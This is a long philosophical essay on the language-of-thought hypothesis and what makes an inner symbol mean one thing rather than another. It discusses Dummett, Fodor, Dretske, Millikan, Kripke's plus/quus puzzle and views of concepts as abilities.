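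The communication argument does cause trouble for versions of the representational theory in which a symbol's content depends only on something private, such as what it is like to have a certain image. Two people could then use all their words alike in every circumstance and yet think entirely different thoughts, which would be very strange. But defenders of inner symbols can say that content depends on how symbols are related to whales and to one another, and other people can investigate those relations. Dummett defended his own appeal to implicit knowledge in much the same way. He saw that such knowledge might seem as hidden as any mental process, and replied that speakers show it in their use of language.

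In a 2001 lecture in Rome, printed in Manganaro's *Language as Our Means of Communication*, Dummett used another of Wittgenstein's arguments. A word has a meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way of using it. If a language belonged to one person alone, only she could judge whether she used its words correctly, so whatever seemed right to her would be right, and there would be no right or wrong way of using them. Wittgenstein had in mind a language that only one person could understand, but Dummett thought the argument also works against a language that only one person does understand, unless it is merely a code for a language that other people share.

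Mentalese might seem to be a private language in this sense, because Fodor does not think of it as a code for English. But Wittgenstein's argument concerns words whose users give them their meanings. Nobody decides what a Mentalese word will mean or has to judge whether they are using it correctly. Its meaning could be independent of what the thinker takes it to mean. Still, if someone sees a shark and her Mentalese word for whales occurs in the belief that there is a whale in front of her, she has made a mistake. A defender of Mentalese must explain why it is a mistake, because otherwise we could just as well say that the word stands for both whales and sharks.

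In the same lecture, Dummett said that "there is no such thing as a bare thought", because every thought needs a vehicle. The vehicle is often words, but not always. A man who sits up in his chair and turns his head may be expressing the thought "What was that strange noise?" without any words going through his mind, and a driver avoiding another car probably thinks in images superimposed on what he sees. So Dummett was objecting to the use of inner representations to explain what it is to understand a word, not denying that people have them.

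### The regress argument

Philosophers often present Dummett's objection as a regress argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an inner word is another item whose significance we have to explain. If we explain it by a further inner item, we have to explain that item too, and so on without end. If we can explain it without a further item, we could have explained the public word without the inner one. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn called a theory "dog-legged" if it reinterprets words in some other medium, such as ideas, "whose own powers explain the significance words take on". The name fits because the explanation goes from words to the mind and only then to the world. Blackburn thought that familiar considerations, including the regress argument, "destroy" any such theory.

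Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, distinguish three versions of the argument, which concern how we learn a language, how we understand it and how it comes to have meaning. They all have the same form:

1. Natural language has a certain feature: for example, people learn it.
2. Defenders of Mentalese appeal to Mentalese to explain this.
3. But Mentalese has the same feature.
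4. If they explain this in the same way, they need a third language, then a fourth, and so on without end.
5. If they explain it in some other way, they could have explained natural language in that way from the start, without bringing in Mentalese.

In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor discussed the version of the objection about learning. On his account, a child learns the English predicate "is a chair" by learning a rule for what it is true of. She must formulate this rule in her inner language, using an inner predicate that applies to chairs. If she also had to learn the inner predicate, she would need another language in which to formulate a rule for it. Fodor answered by denying step 3, because he thought the inner language is innate.

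This stops the regress, but it relies on Fodor's unpopular view that nobody learns concepts. In *Where the Regress Argument Still Goes Wrong*, Margolis and Laurence (1999) point out that even TRUMPET, ELECTRON and CIGAR would then be innate, and that some philosophers have taken this to reduce the language-of-thought hypothesis to absurdity. A reply that left open how much of Mentalese is innate would be better.

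Innateness would not have satisfied Dummett in any case. In *Objections to Chomsky*, a review of a book by the linguist Noam Chomsky, he described the claim that our mastery of language is largely innate as "an evidently empirical thesis, with no very great philosophical consequences". Much the same is true of an innate inner word for whales. Even if a child is born with such a word, we still don't know why it is a word for whales.

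Fodor found the version about understanding harder to answer, because he admitted that Mentalese is "in a certain sense, understood", though he claimed that we understand English in a different sense. He imagined a critic who asks why his explanation doesn't stop at English. If we can understand an inner predicate without representing what it is true of, perhaps we can understand "is a chair" in that way too. Fodor replied that "is a chair" raises a question that the inner predicate does not, because we learn English and Mentalese is innate. Laurence and Margolis object that this answers the version about learning, when the critic was asking about understanding.

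Fodor had a better reply available, which is that people don't have to read their inner sentences. On his theory, someone believes that whales sing when an inner sentence with that meaning plays a certain role in her thinking, so she doesn't also have to understand the sentence. But this reply works only if the inner sentence already means that whales sing. Otherwise, a person who heard an English sentence and produced a Mentalese one would be like Dummett's computer, which translates without understanding.

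Blackburn had in mind the version about meaning, specifically why an expression means what it does and not something else. Tim Crane replied in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that Mentalese sentences get their meaning in a very different way from public sentences. This avoids an infinite regress, but Crane recognized that he then has to say what that way is. His reply does not by itself explain why we shouldn't account for the meaning of English sentences in the same way and leave out Mentalese.

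Fodor had a reason for explaining the meaning of words through inner symbols. When you see a chair, you may be unable to avoid thinking of it as a chair, but you can easily avoid saying "chair". Whether people say a word depends partly on what they want to communicate, so chairs probably cause thoughts of chairs much more reliably than they cause people to say "chair". A theory that explains meaning by reliable causal connections is therefore more likely to work for inner symbols than for words. This seems a good reason if one accepts that kind of theory, but not everyone does.

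### Do inner symbols have independent support?

Laurence and Margolis think that all these replies concede too much. The regress argument assumes that the only reason to believe in Mentalese is that it explains how we learn or understand natural language, or how words get their meanings. If there are other reasons, Mentalese is not redundant, even if we can explain the meaning of English words without mentioning it. One could hold that English words get their meanings from how people use them, and that inner symbols get theirs from their roles in thought. The two explanations would be of the same general type, but neither would depend on the other, so no regress could start. Defenders of Mentalese also have arguments that do not begin from the meaning of words, such as the argument from our ability to think indefinitely many thoughts. An opponent would have to refute all of those arguments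 too, and would then hardly need the regress argument.

Jonathan Knowles replied in 1998 that explaining how we understand natural language must be a central part of the case for Mentalese. He also defended the answers that Laurence and Margolis had found inadequate. He thought Mentalese is more plausible if it is innate, since it is hard to see how anyone could learn a language without some prior understanding. And he argued that the case for Mentalese already presupposes that we cannot explain meaning scientifically through the relations between public words and the world. If so, we have to start with the meanings of inner symbols.

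Margolis and Laurence answered with examples of creatures that have no language. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, has to find about a thousand of its food stores to survive a typical winter. Studies show that it does not find them by smell or by a fixed search routine, and Margolis and Laurence conclude that it uses a flexible inner map. Bees and ants navigate by the sun and keep track of their own movements, and the psychologist Charles Gallistel concluded that they must process symbols. Infants and people who have lost their language can also solve problems that seem to require inner representations. These abilities would give us a reason to postulate representations even if we were not trying to explain how anyone understands English.

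Margolis and Laurence also denied that a defender of inner symbols has to explain the meaning of words by the meaning of thoughts. Ruth Millikan explains both kinds of meaning by biological function, but she gives separate accounts of beliefs, desires and the various kinds of sentence. One could combine an account like hers with Mentalese. Margolis and Laurence did not endorse any particular theory of this sort, but the possibility of one shows that Knowles's requirement is too strong.

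They seem to have the stronger argument. The nutcracker is poor evidence for a *language* of thought, since it may need only a map. But the regress argument would count against inner representations of any kind, so evidence for inner maps is enough to answer it. Knowles is right that much of the case for language-like symbols in people draws on language. But most of that evidence concerns our ability to think and draw inferences, and it would remain even if we could explain the meaning of "whale" directly.

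Dummett answered a very similar charge of redundancy against his own view. A critic may say that if speakers must show their implicit knowledge in how they use words, we should describe the use and leave out the knowledge. Dummett replied with a story about a Martian who watches people play chess and learns to predict their moves in detail, but does not realise that they are playing a game. The Martian would not know which moves are legal or what counts as winning. A description of regularities in what the players do therefore leaves out something important, which we need the players' knowledge of the rules to explain.

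Laurence and Margolis defend inner symbols in the same way, by pointing to things that would otherwise remain unexplained. Dummett could answer that the chess players would recognise the rules as theirs, whereas no one recognises a sentence of Mentalese. This difference is real, but it does not make inner symbols redundant, because people rely on many processes that they would not recognise from a description.

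### Why Dummett's question remains

Dummett asks only once what makes an inner item a representation of a particular concept, and he points out that appealing to an image doesn't answer this, so his passage contains no infinite regress. His question would be a good one even if nobody had tried to explain natural language with inner symbols. Independent support for inner symbols therefore gives us reason to believe that they exist, and perhaps that his question has an answer, but it doesn't supply the answer.

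Defenders of inner symbols may reply that scientists often have good reason to believe in something before they understand how it works. Biologists had strong evidence for genes decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. This shows that an unanswered question doesn't by itself refute the theory. But biologists could identify a gene by its effects on inheritance without knowing its chemistry, whereas the theory of inner symbols relies in its explanations on the symbols' content, which we don't yet understand. On Fodor's account, believing that whales sing requires having a symbol that means that whales sing. If we can't say what gives the symbol that meaning, we can't say why having it amounts to believing that whales sing and not that large sea animals do.

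The same goes for the nutcracker. Suppose one state of its brain corresponds to a store of seeds under a certain log. Something must make that state stand for the store rather than the log, the smell of the ground nearby, or nothing at all. Describing the cells and their connections describes a vehicle but doesn't settle whether the vehicle has this content.

Dummett's question therefore counts most directly against the sufficiency claim, that having an internal representation of the right kind is enough for having a concept. Until someone says what the right kind is, we learn very little from that claim. The question does not refute the claim that concepts are mental representations, though anyone who makes that claim must still explain what makes a given item the concept WHALE. The question hardly affects the necessity claim, because Dummett allowed that psychologists might discover inner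 mechanisms behind our use of words, and those mechanisms might involve representations that every thinker needs.

The question does not show that concepts are abilities either, since we can also ask what makes an ability to sort animals an ability to recognise whales in particular. But it does mean that a defender of inner symbols cannot explain a symbol's content by appealing to another symbol whose content she takes for granted. Her explanation must also allow for mistakes, such as thinking that a shark is a whale.

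## What could make an inner symbol stand for one thing and not another?

Suppose an inner symbol occurs in Nora's thinking when she sees a horse. We can call it H, since naming it after horses would assume what it means. One night she sees a cow in a dark field, H occurs again, and she believes there is a horse there. We want to say that H stands for horses and that Nora has made a mistake. Dummett asks what makes this description right.

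If an inner reader gave H its meaning, we would still have to explain how that reader understood H. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, therefore asked for a condition C, stated without words like "means", "believes" or "intends", such that a symbol represents something if and only if C holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why H represents anything at all from the question of why it represents horses in particular. Philosophers have worked mostly on the second question.

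The old suggestion that H represents horses because it resembles them faces two problems. If H resembles a horse, the horse also resembles H, but horses don't represent symbols. Resemblance also fails to single out one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. This suggests that what a representation stands for depends on what caused it.

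### The disjunction problem

According to the simplest causal theory, a symbol stands for whatever regularly causes it. Horses regularly cause H, but so do cows on dark nights, so H would stand for anything that is either a horse or a cow at night. When Nora looks at the cow, she would then believe, correctly, that there is a horse or a cow at night in the field. The same applies to anything else she might mistake for a horse, so the theory makes error impossible. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem because the theory gives H a meaning with an "or" in it.

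If H stood for whatever it correlates with best, that would not make it stand for horses alone, because H always correlates at least as well with the disjunction "horse or cow at night". Suppose horses cause 98 of every 100 occurrences of H and cows at night cause the other two. Given H, the probability that there is a horse is 0.98, and the probability that there is a horse or a cow at night is 1.

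H can also have the wrong sort of cause when Nora makes no mistake. If someone asks her what jockeys ride, the question makes her think of horses, but H doesn't stand for questions. And whenever she sees a horse, a pattern of light on her retina comes between the horse and H. The distality problem is to explain why H stands for the horse and not for the pattern. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory of content must solve both problems together.

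### Dretske: information and learning

Fred Dretske proposed a more careful causal theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Cohen, in *Information and Content*, sets out his definition. A signal r carries the information that p, for a receiver with background knowledge k, if

P(p | r, k) = 1, while P(p | k) < 1.

The connection must also be more than a coincidence. If two rooms happen to be equally warm, a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because its reading wouldn't change if only the other room cooled.

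Most signals carry a lot of information in this sense. A signal that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing normally also carries the information that someone is pressing the button, but a person can believe that the bell is ringing without believing anything about the button. Dretske therefore identified a signal's content with the most specific information it carries. That would explain why H stands for horses and not for animals in general, if H carried the information that there is a horse. But cows at night sometimes cause H, so the probability of a horse given H is less than 1, and H doesn't carry that information.

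Dretske's solution was to consider only the period when Nora learns to use the symbol. A teacher shows her horses in good light and makes sure nothing else triggers H. During this period, H carries the information that a horse is present, and this fixes its content. After that, a cow can trigger H and produce a false belief.

Fodor objected that learning doesn't end at a definite moment, and that innate symbols would have no learning period. But he thought another problem was worse. If Nora had come across a cow on a dark night during her training, H would presumably have occurred, since cows at night trigger it later. So training had correlated H with things that were either horses or cows at night all along, though the teacher never happened to present a cow. Dretske can't ignore what would have happened, because his notion of information depends on it.

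Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected Nora if she had responded to a cow. This does distinguish cows from horses, but only because the teacher intends Nora to use H for horses. That intention has its own content, which we would also have to explain. Nor does a symbol always stand for the things used to train it. Cohen reports Barry Loewer's point that a child can learn a word for aardvarks entirely from pictures, and the word will still stand for aardvarks, not pictures of them.

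### Fodor: asymmetric dependence

Perhaps we could do without a teacher and say that H stands for whatever would cause it under good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance. But the right conditions depend on what the symbol stands for. A microscope helps us recognise a paramecium but not a horse. The right conditions also depend on what else Nora believes. If she is convinced that the animals in the field are mechanical models, seeing a real horse in broad daylight may not make her think it is a horse. And even in perfect conditions, horses aren't the only things that can cause H, because thinking about jockeys can also make her think about horses.

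Fodor later gave up looking for conditions in which only horses cause H. He noticed that there is something lopsided about the various causes. Cows at night can trigger H only because horses can, whereas horses would trigger H even if cows never did. In the version he published in 1990, H stands for horses if:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. Horses have actually caused some occurrences of H.
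3. If anything else causes H, the connection between it and H depends on the connection between horses and H, and not the other way round.

We can apply the third condition by imagining each connection broken in turn. If Nora's night vision improved, cows in the dark would no longer trigger H, but horses still would. If horses stopped triggering H, cows that look like horses in the dark would stop triggering it too. So H stands for horses, and Nora's belief about the cow is false. The condition also handles the question about jockeys, which triggers H only because horses can. Fodor meant the dependence to hold at a given time, regardless of how Nora acquired H. If she learned about horses from a picture book, pictures triggered H before horses did, but now they trigger it only because horses do.

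We need to explain why the connections depend on each other in this way without assuming mental content, because content is what we set out to explain. This rules out the obvious answer, that a cow triggers H only when Nora takes it for a horse, since taking something for a horse is already a mental state with content. If we consider H only as a pattern of activity in the brain, it is hard to see why its other causes should depend on whether horses can cause it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could presumably produce H even if horses couldn't.

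Fodor answered the request for an explanation by saying that he claimed only to have found a sufficient condition. If the dependence holds, H stands for horses. He didn't have to show that it holds in actual brains or explain why it would. This modest aim would be enough to show that a physical thing could have content without an interpreter.

Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, argues that the condition isn't sufficient. He imagines a substance, ABC, that isn't water but behaves differently from it only in gravity too strong for any human being to survive. Nobody could ever tell the two apart, so in any circumstance we could reach, ABC can cause any thought that water can. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to think of water, so Fodor's second condition excludes it. But if there are traces of ABC in our lakes, it has caused some of our thoughts about water. Neither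 substance's connection to our symbol for water depends on the other's in the way Fodor requires, so his theory implies that the symbol also stands for ABC. Boghossian thinks ABC would merely be an impurity, like the iron pyrites in early samples of gold.

Fodor admitted that his theory is slightly verificationist, because it lets what we can think about depend on what we can tell apart, but he thought this was harmless. Someone with no firm opinion about ABC might agree. But people seem to have thought about gold before they could tell it from every imitation, which makes it doubtful that we can think about one thing rather than another only if we can tell them apart.

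### Millikan and the frog

Biologists describe things as going wrong without mentioning anyone's intentions. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because pineal glands exist today as a result of earlier ones secreting it. In his later work, Dretske used this idea to propose that a symbol stands for what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that this combination of correlation and function fails, though he thought it pointed towards a better theory.

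Ruth Millikan's theory, the best-known version of *teleosemantics*, explains what a symbol stands for less by what triggers it than by what uses it. David Papineau illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, look up when they hear an eagle call, and look down when they hear a snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. The leopard call means that there is a leopard, however often the caller is wrong, because running into a tree is the right response to one.

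Natural selection probably never acted on a particular symbol in Nora's brain, but defenders of teleosemantics allow that learning can also give things functions. Suppose that H makes Nora fetch a saddle, and that she keeps doing this because there has usually been a horse to put it on. On the night of the cow, H makes her carry a saddle into the field for nothing. The systems that use H need a horse to be there to succeed as they did before, so H stands for horses and not for anything that is either a horse or a cow at night.

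This is an advance, but it doesn't settle exactly what H stands for. Philosophers usually show this with an example about frogs. When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of vision, a certain state in its brain makes it snap, even if the thing is a pellet from a BB gun. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state means that there is a fly, but not if it means that there is a small dark moving thing. Nearly all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies, so frogs caught the same insects whichever of the two they were snapping at, and natural selection couldn't favor one over the other.

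A defender of Millikan can reply that frogs with this state survived because they got food, not because what they caught was small and dark, so the state means that there is food. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, thinks that the details of Millikan's theory answer objections of this kind. But a critic may point out that nothing in the frog's eye detects nutritional value, and that it seems odd to say the frog represents food when it responds only to size, darkness and movement.

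Perhaps nothing settles what the frog's state means, and that may not be a serious problem. The frog does only one thing with the state, and perhaps only we distinguish between "fly", "food" and "small dark thing". Kingsbury says that indeterminacy would be a fault in a theory of states that belong to complex representational systems, which suggests that we can tolerate it in simpler ones. Nora differs from the frog because she can think that some horses are too old to ride, and so can distinguish horses from animals one can ride. Yet her saddle works equally well whichever of these H stands for. If teleosemantics can't distinguish these contents, something else about her must determine which one H has.

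### The symbol's role in thinking

According to functional-role theories, H stands for one thing and not another because of how Nora uses it in her thinking. She infers from "that is an H" that it is an animal, but she doesn't infer that anyone can ride it. If the animal in the field moos, she takes back her belief, which she would have no reason to do if H stood for horses or cows at night. The approach works especially well for logical words. It is hard to think of anything that causes the concept AND the way horses cause H, but we can say a lot about AND by describing how people infer "p" from "p and q".

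Roles also seem to help with a puzzle from W. V. O. Quine that causes alone can't solve. No horse could ever cause H without undetached horse parts being there too, such as a leg still on the animal. So no causal test, not even Fodor's, can show whether H stands for horses or for those parts. Cohen reports that in 1994 Fodor himself turned to inferences to solve it. One might say, for example, that Nora counts one H where there are many horse parts. But Quine would ask why her symbol for "one" means one and not something that fits the horse parts equally well. If we reinterpret enough of her symbols together, the pattern of inferences can stay the same.

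A role theorist can reply that roles extend into the world. Nora's symbols are connected to what she perceives and does as well as to one another, and these connections limit how far we can reinterpret them. Using both kinds of connection is more plausible than using either alone, but it brings back the problem of the cow. Responding to cows at night is as much a part of what H does in Nora as leading her to think of animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if something's role consists of what it is actually disposed to do, it can't fail to play that role. We could say that H has a normal role and departs from it when Nora sees the cow, but then we have to explain what makes a role normal. We also have to say how much of the role matters, since no two people draw all the same inferences.

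### Structural correspondence

The theories so far try to explain a symbol's content by its causes, functions or inferences. Another approach is to start with a whole system of symbols and look for something in the world that it matches. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal items with external ones in which relations among the internal items preserve relations among the external ones. The relations needn't be the same. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in certain places, and the cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other. The pattern of excitation thus corresponds to a pattern of distances.

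Nora might similarly have a system of symbols in which H has stronger connections to her symbol for donkeys than to her symbol for cows, and so on for all the animals she knows. But a pattern that fits the animals also fits their names, their photographs and any other large enough collection, if we arrange it in the right way. Correspondence alone would therefore make almost everything a representation of almost everything else.

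Defenders reply that a correspondence matters only if the system uses it. The system must perform some task, and its success must depend on how well the internal structure matches the things the task involves. In several models of how rats plan routes, the cells become active while the rat isn't moving, and the connections between them pick out a short way to the goal. If the connections are wrong, the rat takes a longer route. We can therefore explain why the cells represent places in the maze and not some other collection that happens to have the same structure, and how the map can be inaccurate.

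This seems right for rats in mazes. But we can't say that the rat has failed at its task until we know what the task is, and the natural way to find out is to ask what the mechanism evolved or learned to do. Structural correspondence therefore faces some of the same difficulties that came up with the frog. In Nora's case it also has to explain how one item in the system gets applied to a particular animal, since she may have an accurate map of the animal kingdom and still put the cow in the wrong place on it.

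### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised the most difficult form of the question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Nora has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she ought to have said 5. Perhaps she meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
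x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum Nora has done so far fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about Nora makes it true that she meant plus.

Nora may say she was following a rule. To add two numbers, she makes a heap for each, puts the heaps together and counts the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant something that agrees with counting except when one of the original heaps had 57 or more things. Any rule she quotes will consist of words or symbols, and we can raise the same question about those. An inner symbol for plus has the same problem, because its past occurrences also fit both functions.

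Nora would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier, but Kripke gave three reasons why this disposition isn't enough to establish that she meant plus rather than quus. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and some functions differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, she also has dispositions to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her answers fit some other function perfectly, and we would have to say that she computes that function without error. Third, the fact that she would say 125 doesn't seem to explain why she *should*.

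Kripke's second reason is the disjunction problem again, because H fits "horse or cow at night" perfectly if we count all of Nora's responses. His other reasons would still apply even if we could set her mistakes aside.

The sceptic's problem also arises for the view that concepts are abilities, which doesn't rely on inner symbols to explain anything. On this view, Nora means plus because she can add. But everything she has done so far would equally count as exercising the ability to compute quus. To say that she has the ability to add, and that some of her answers are failures to exercise it properly, we need to know which function her answers should match, and that is what the sceptic asked.

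One way to defend dispositions is to describe them more carefully. Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that Nora's dispositions include checking and correcting her work. If she forgets to carry, she will change her answer when she goes over the sum, but no amount of checking will make her change 125 to 5. Similarly, she would take back her thought about the cow if she walked up to it. As for very long numbers, Fodor pointed out in 1990 that scientists routinely idealise. Physicists describe how a gas would behave if its molecules took up no space, although no such gas exists. We might likewise say that Nora would give the sum of any two numbers if she had unlimited time and memory.

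This reply excludes quus, but it is less clear that it leaves only plus. Some people make mistakes that they would never correct, and we can't define the ideal conditions as those in which Nora would give the right answers, because which answers are right depends on what she means. Physicists have a theory of which features of a gas they can ignore, but we don't yet have a comparable theory of adding.

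The other reply denies that meaning plus must consist in something else. Perhaps it is simply a fact about Nora that she means plus, one we can't restate in terms of her past answers, her dispositions or her brain. Kripke considered this and found it mysterious. He preferred to say that there is no such fact, and that we are justified in saying Nora means plus as long as her answers agree with her community's. Fodor would also have rejected the non-reductive reply. "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", he wrote, because he didn't expect it to appear on the physicists' final list of basic properties. Boghossian answers that this begs the question, since Fodor gives no reason to think every real property must be on that list or fixed by the properties that are.

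Boghossian is right that Fodor hasn't proved his point. But the non-reductive reply doesn't explain why Nora means plus when a pocket calculator perhaps doesn't, or how a change in her brain could change what she means. It may be true that Nora means plus and that no further fact makes it so, but this doesn't help someone who asked Dummett's question in order to learn how an inner symbol comes to have a content.

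### What an answer must deliver

A satisfactory answer must give H a determinate content, but it is hard to say how determinate. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no available theory based on information or function picks out contents as fine as we assume mental representations to have, since none can separate cows from undetached cow parts. If she is right, this is a serious failure, because people can surely think about one without thinking about the other. The case of Orwell and Blair raises the standard further. Fodor appealed to two inner words to distinguish thoughts about the same man, and theorists who don't do this need some other way. It would be unreasonable to demand such precision for the frog, but a theory should distinguish two contents whenever the thinker can.

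The answer must also leave room for misrepresentation, even in good conditions. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that our experiences might misrepresent the world in the same way every time. For example, it could turn out that nothing has the colours we see. She thinks that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have difficulty allowing for this, because they tie content so closely to what is actually there when things go well. It would be strange if a theory of content could rule this out in advance. In the much simpler case of Nora's mistake about the cow, the theory has to imply that her belief is false without assuming that anyone, including Nora, already understands H as a symbol for horses.

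## Could concepts be abilities instead?

Theories of content are meant to explain what makes an inner symbol stand for horses or cats. On the ability view, we can say what it is for Nora to have the concept CAT without mentioning such a symbol. She has the concept because she can tell cats from foxes, infer that something is an animal when told it is a cat, and use the word "cat" correctly. Her brain must make all this possible, but whether anything in her brain stands for cats is a separate question.

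### Versions of the view

Defenders of the view disagree about which abilities matter. Dummett was mainly interested in the use of words, though he allowed that a child may have some concepts before she can talk. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker hold that to have a concept is to have mastered the use of a word, so on their view a dog could recognise cats without having the concept CAT. In *Two Conceptions of Language* (2012), Hacker describes learning a language as learning techniques for applying words, and denies that it involves acquiring unconscious computational skills.

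Anthony Kenny distinguishes an ability from its exercise and from its physical basis, which he calls its vehicle. In his example, whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol isn't the same thing as the power to make people drunk. It doesn't represent drunkenness either. Similarly, the state of Nora's brain that lets her recognise cats may be neither the concept CAT nor a representation of cats.

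Glock agrees that having a concept is an ability, but he denies that the concept itself is one. The concept CAT applies to cats, whereas Nora's ability to recognise cats doesn't apply to anything. Bulov replies that a concept applies to the things we can detect and associate with it. But if Nora's concept PAPAYA applied to whatever she associates with it, a mango she took for a papaya would fall under it, and she wouldn't be mistaken. Glock's position seems better, and ability theorists lose little by adopting it, because they can still explain what it is to have a concept.

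Bulov's own version, which he calls abilitism, is the most elaborate. He argues that no single ability is enough to have a concept. His example is someone who chats about tomtits and likes their black heads, but thinks they are mammals. Bulov says she lacks the concept TOMTIT because she can't classify tomtits properly. This seems wrong, because her belief that tomtits are mammals is false only if it is about tomtits, just as sailors who thought whales were fish were still thinking about whales.

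Bulov also thinks that a collection of abilities is not enough. He expects us to switch faster between spotting a tiger and explaining what a tiger is than between spotting a chair and explaining what a tiger is. He supports this with experiments in which people respond faster to a word if they have just seen a picture of the same kind of thing. He concludes that each concept includes a managing ability that coordinates the others. A shared mental image couldn't do this, he argues, because gold and fool's gold look alike, and the square root of two doesn't look like anything. But a shared inner word for tigers would explain the quick switching at least as well. Dummett's question would also arise again, because we would have to ask what makes a managing ability the one for tigers.

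The general case for the ability view doesn't depend on the managing ability. Bulov points out that psychologists who credit infants with a concept usually show only that the infants can do something, such as tell a larger object from a smaller one, and then infer that they have a representation. Abilities also come in degrees, and having a concept seems to as well. For example, someone may know that a certain bird has a black head but be unable to pick it out from other birds with black heads. This second point is less persuasive, because a defender of inner symbols can answer that this person has the whole symbol but knows little about the bird.

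### Two more exact conditions

Nobody can sort ands from other things, so the abilities that matter for the concept AND are abilities to make inferences. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke gives what he calls a *possession condition* for it. AND is the concept C that a thinker has only if she finds the following steps compelling, and does so because they have these forms:

- from "p C q" to "p"
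- from "p C q" to "q"
- from the two premises "p", "q" to "p C q"

She must find the steps *primitively* compelling, which means that she doesn't accept them because she has inferred from something else that they are correct. Peacocke also requires that a concept's possession condition not mention thoughts in which the thinker already uses that concept. Otherwise the condition would assume what it is supposed to explain.

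A possession condition must also settle what the concept stands for. As Heck notes, Peacocke requires a *determination theory* for this purpose. For AND, we can assume that the three steps never lead from truths to a falsehood. The third step then requires "p C q" to be true when "p" and "q" are both true, and the first two require it to be false when either is false. This is the truth table for "and". The rules for "tonk", a word invented by the logician Arthur Prior, fail this test. They allow one to infer "p tonk q" from "p", and "q" from "p tonk q". If "p" is true and "q" is false, no truth value for "p tonk q" makes both steps truth-preserving.

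Peacocke thinks concepts are Fregean senses, not abilities, but he explains having a concept in terms of what a thinker is ready to do. A similar condition for CAT would presumably mention the thinker's responses to cats she sees as well as her inferences, and it is much harder to say which inferences it should include.

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on all concepts, the *Generality Constraint*, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, she must also be able to think that a is G. For example, if Nora can think that Felix is hungry and that Rex is asleep, she can also think that Felix is asleep. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as Felix being a prime number. On his account, when Nora thinks that Felix is hungry, she jointly exercises the ability to think of Felix and the ability to think of something as hungry.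 He expressly declined to commit himself to inner symbols.

Fodor called a similar pattern systematicity and thought it was a psychological law that inner symbols explain, whereas Evans thought the constraint was part of what it is to have concepts. On Evans's account, a frog that snaps at small dark things doesn't have the concept FLY just because it responds to flies, since it can't also think that flies are rare.

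### Can sorting and inferring single out a concept?

In his 2004 paper *Having Concepts*, Fodor attacked what he called "concept pragmatism". He took its core claim to be that having a concept consists in being able to sort the things it applies to, or to draw certain inferences, or both. He argued that we can't describe the right sorting or the right inferences without assuming that the person already has the concept.

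Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has a concept of barking things but not the concept DOG could then separate dogs from everything else. We can distinguish her from someone who has the concept DOG by asking how each would sort a dog that couldn't bark. But no such test works for TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so someone sorting by one concept would agree with someone sorting by the other about every possible figure. Yet Fodor thinks a person could have one concept without the other. He concludes that sorting figures shows someone has the concept TRIANGULAR only if she sorts them *as* triangular, which she can do only if she already has the concept.

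An ability theorist can reply that two people may reach the same results by exercising different abilities. For example, one may identify triangles by counting corners and the other by counting sides. If we cover the corners with bits of paper, the first person has to stop, while the second can carry on. This test distinguishes them without assuming that either has the concept TRIANGULAR or TRILATERAL, though it does assume that they have concepts of corners and sides, which need their own accounts. The reply also works for Fodor's other pairs, TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME, and WATER and H₂O, because at least one concept in each pair is built from others. It would fail if two simple concepts necessarily applied to the same things and people used them in exactly the same way. Fodor could say that such a case involved two inner words, but it is hard to see why we should say that it involved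 two concepts.

Fodor's argument about AND is harder to answer. He accepts that rules of inference can define the word "and", even though the logician who states them uses a language that already has a word for it. But he repeats his earlier point about learning, that a child would already need the concept to understand such a rule. Peacocke's condition seems to lead to the same problem. To find the step from "p and q" to "p" compelling, a person must understand the premise, which contains the concept AND.

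Georges Rey replies in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004) that Fodor's own earlier work shows how to avoid this circle, by defining mental states in terms of their functions and the computations they take part in. For example, we can say that Nora has the concept AND if there is some way of joining two sentences such that she moves from the joined sentence to each part, and from the parts to the joined sentence. We use the word "and" to say this, but Nora doesn't have to understand it before she starts making these moves. Her readiness to make them is at least part of understanding it. Fodor can't easily object, because he answered Dennett's chess program example by saying that thinkers can follow rules they don't represent.

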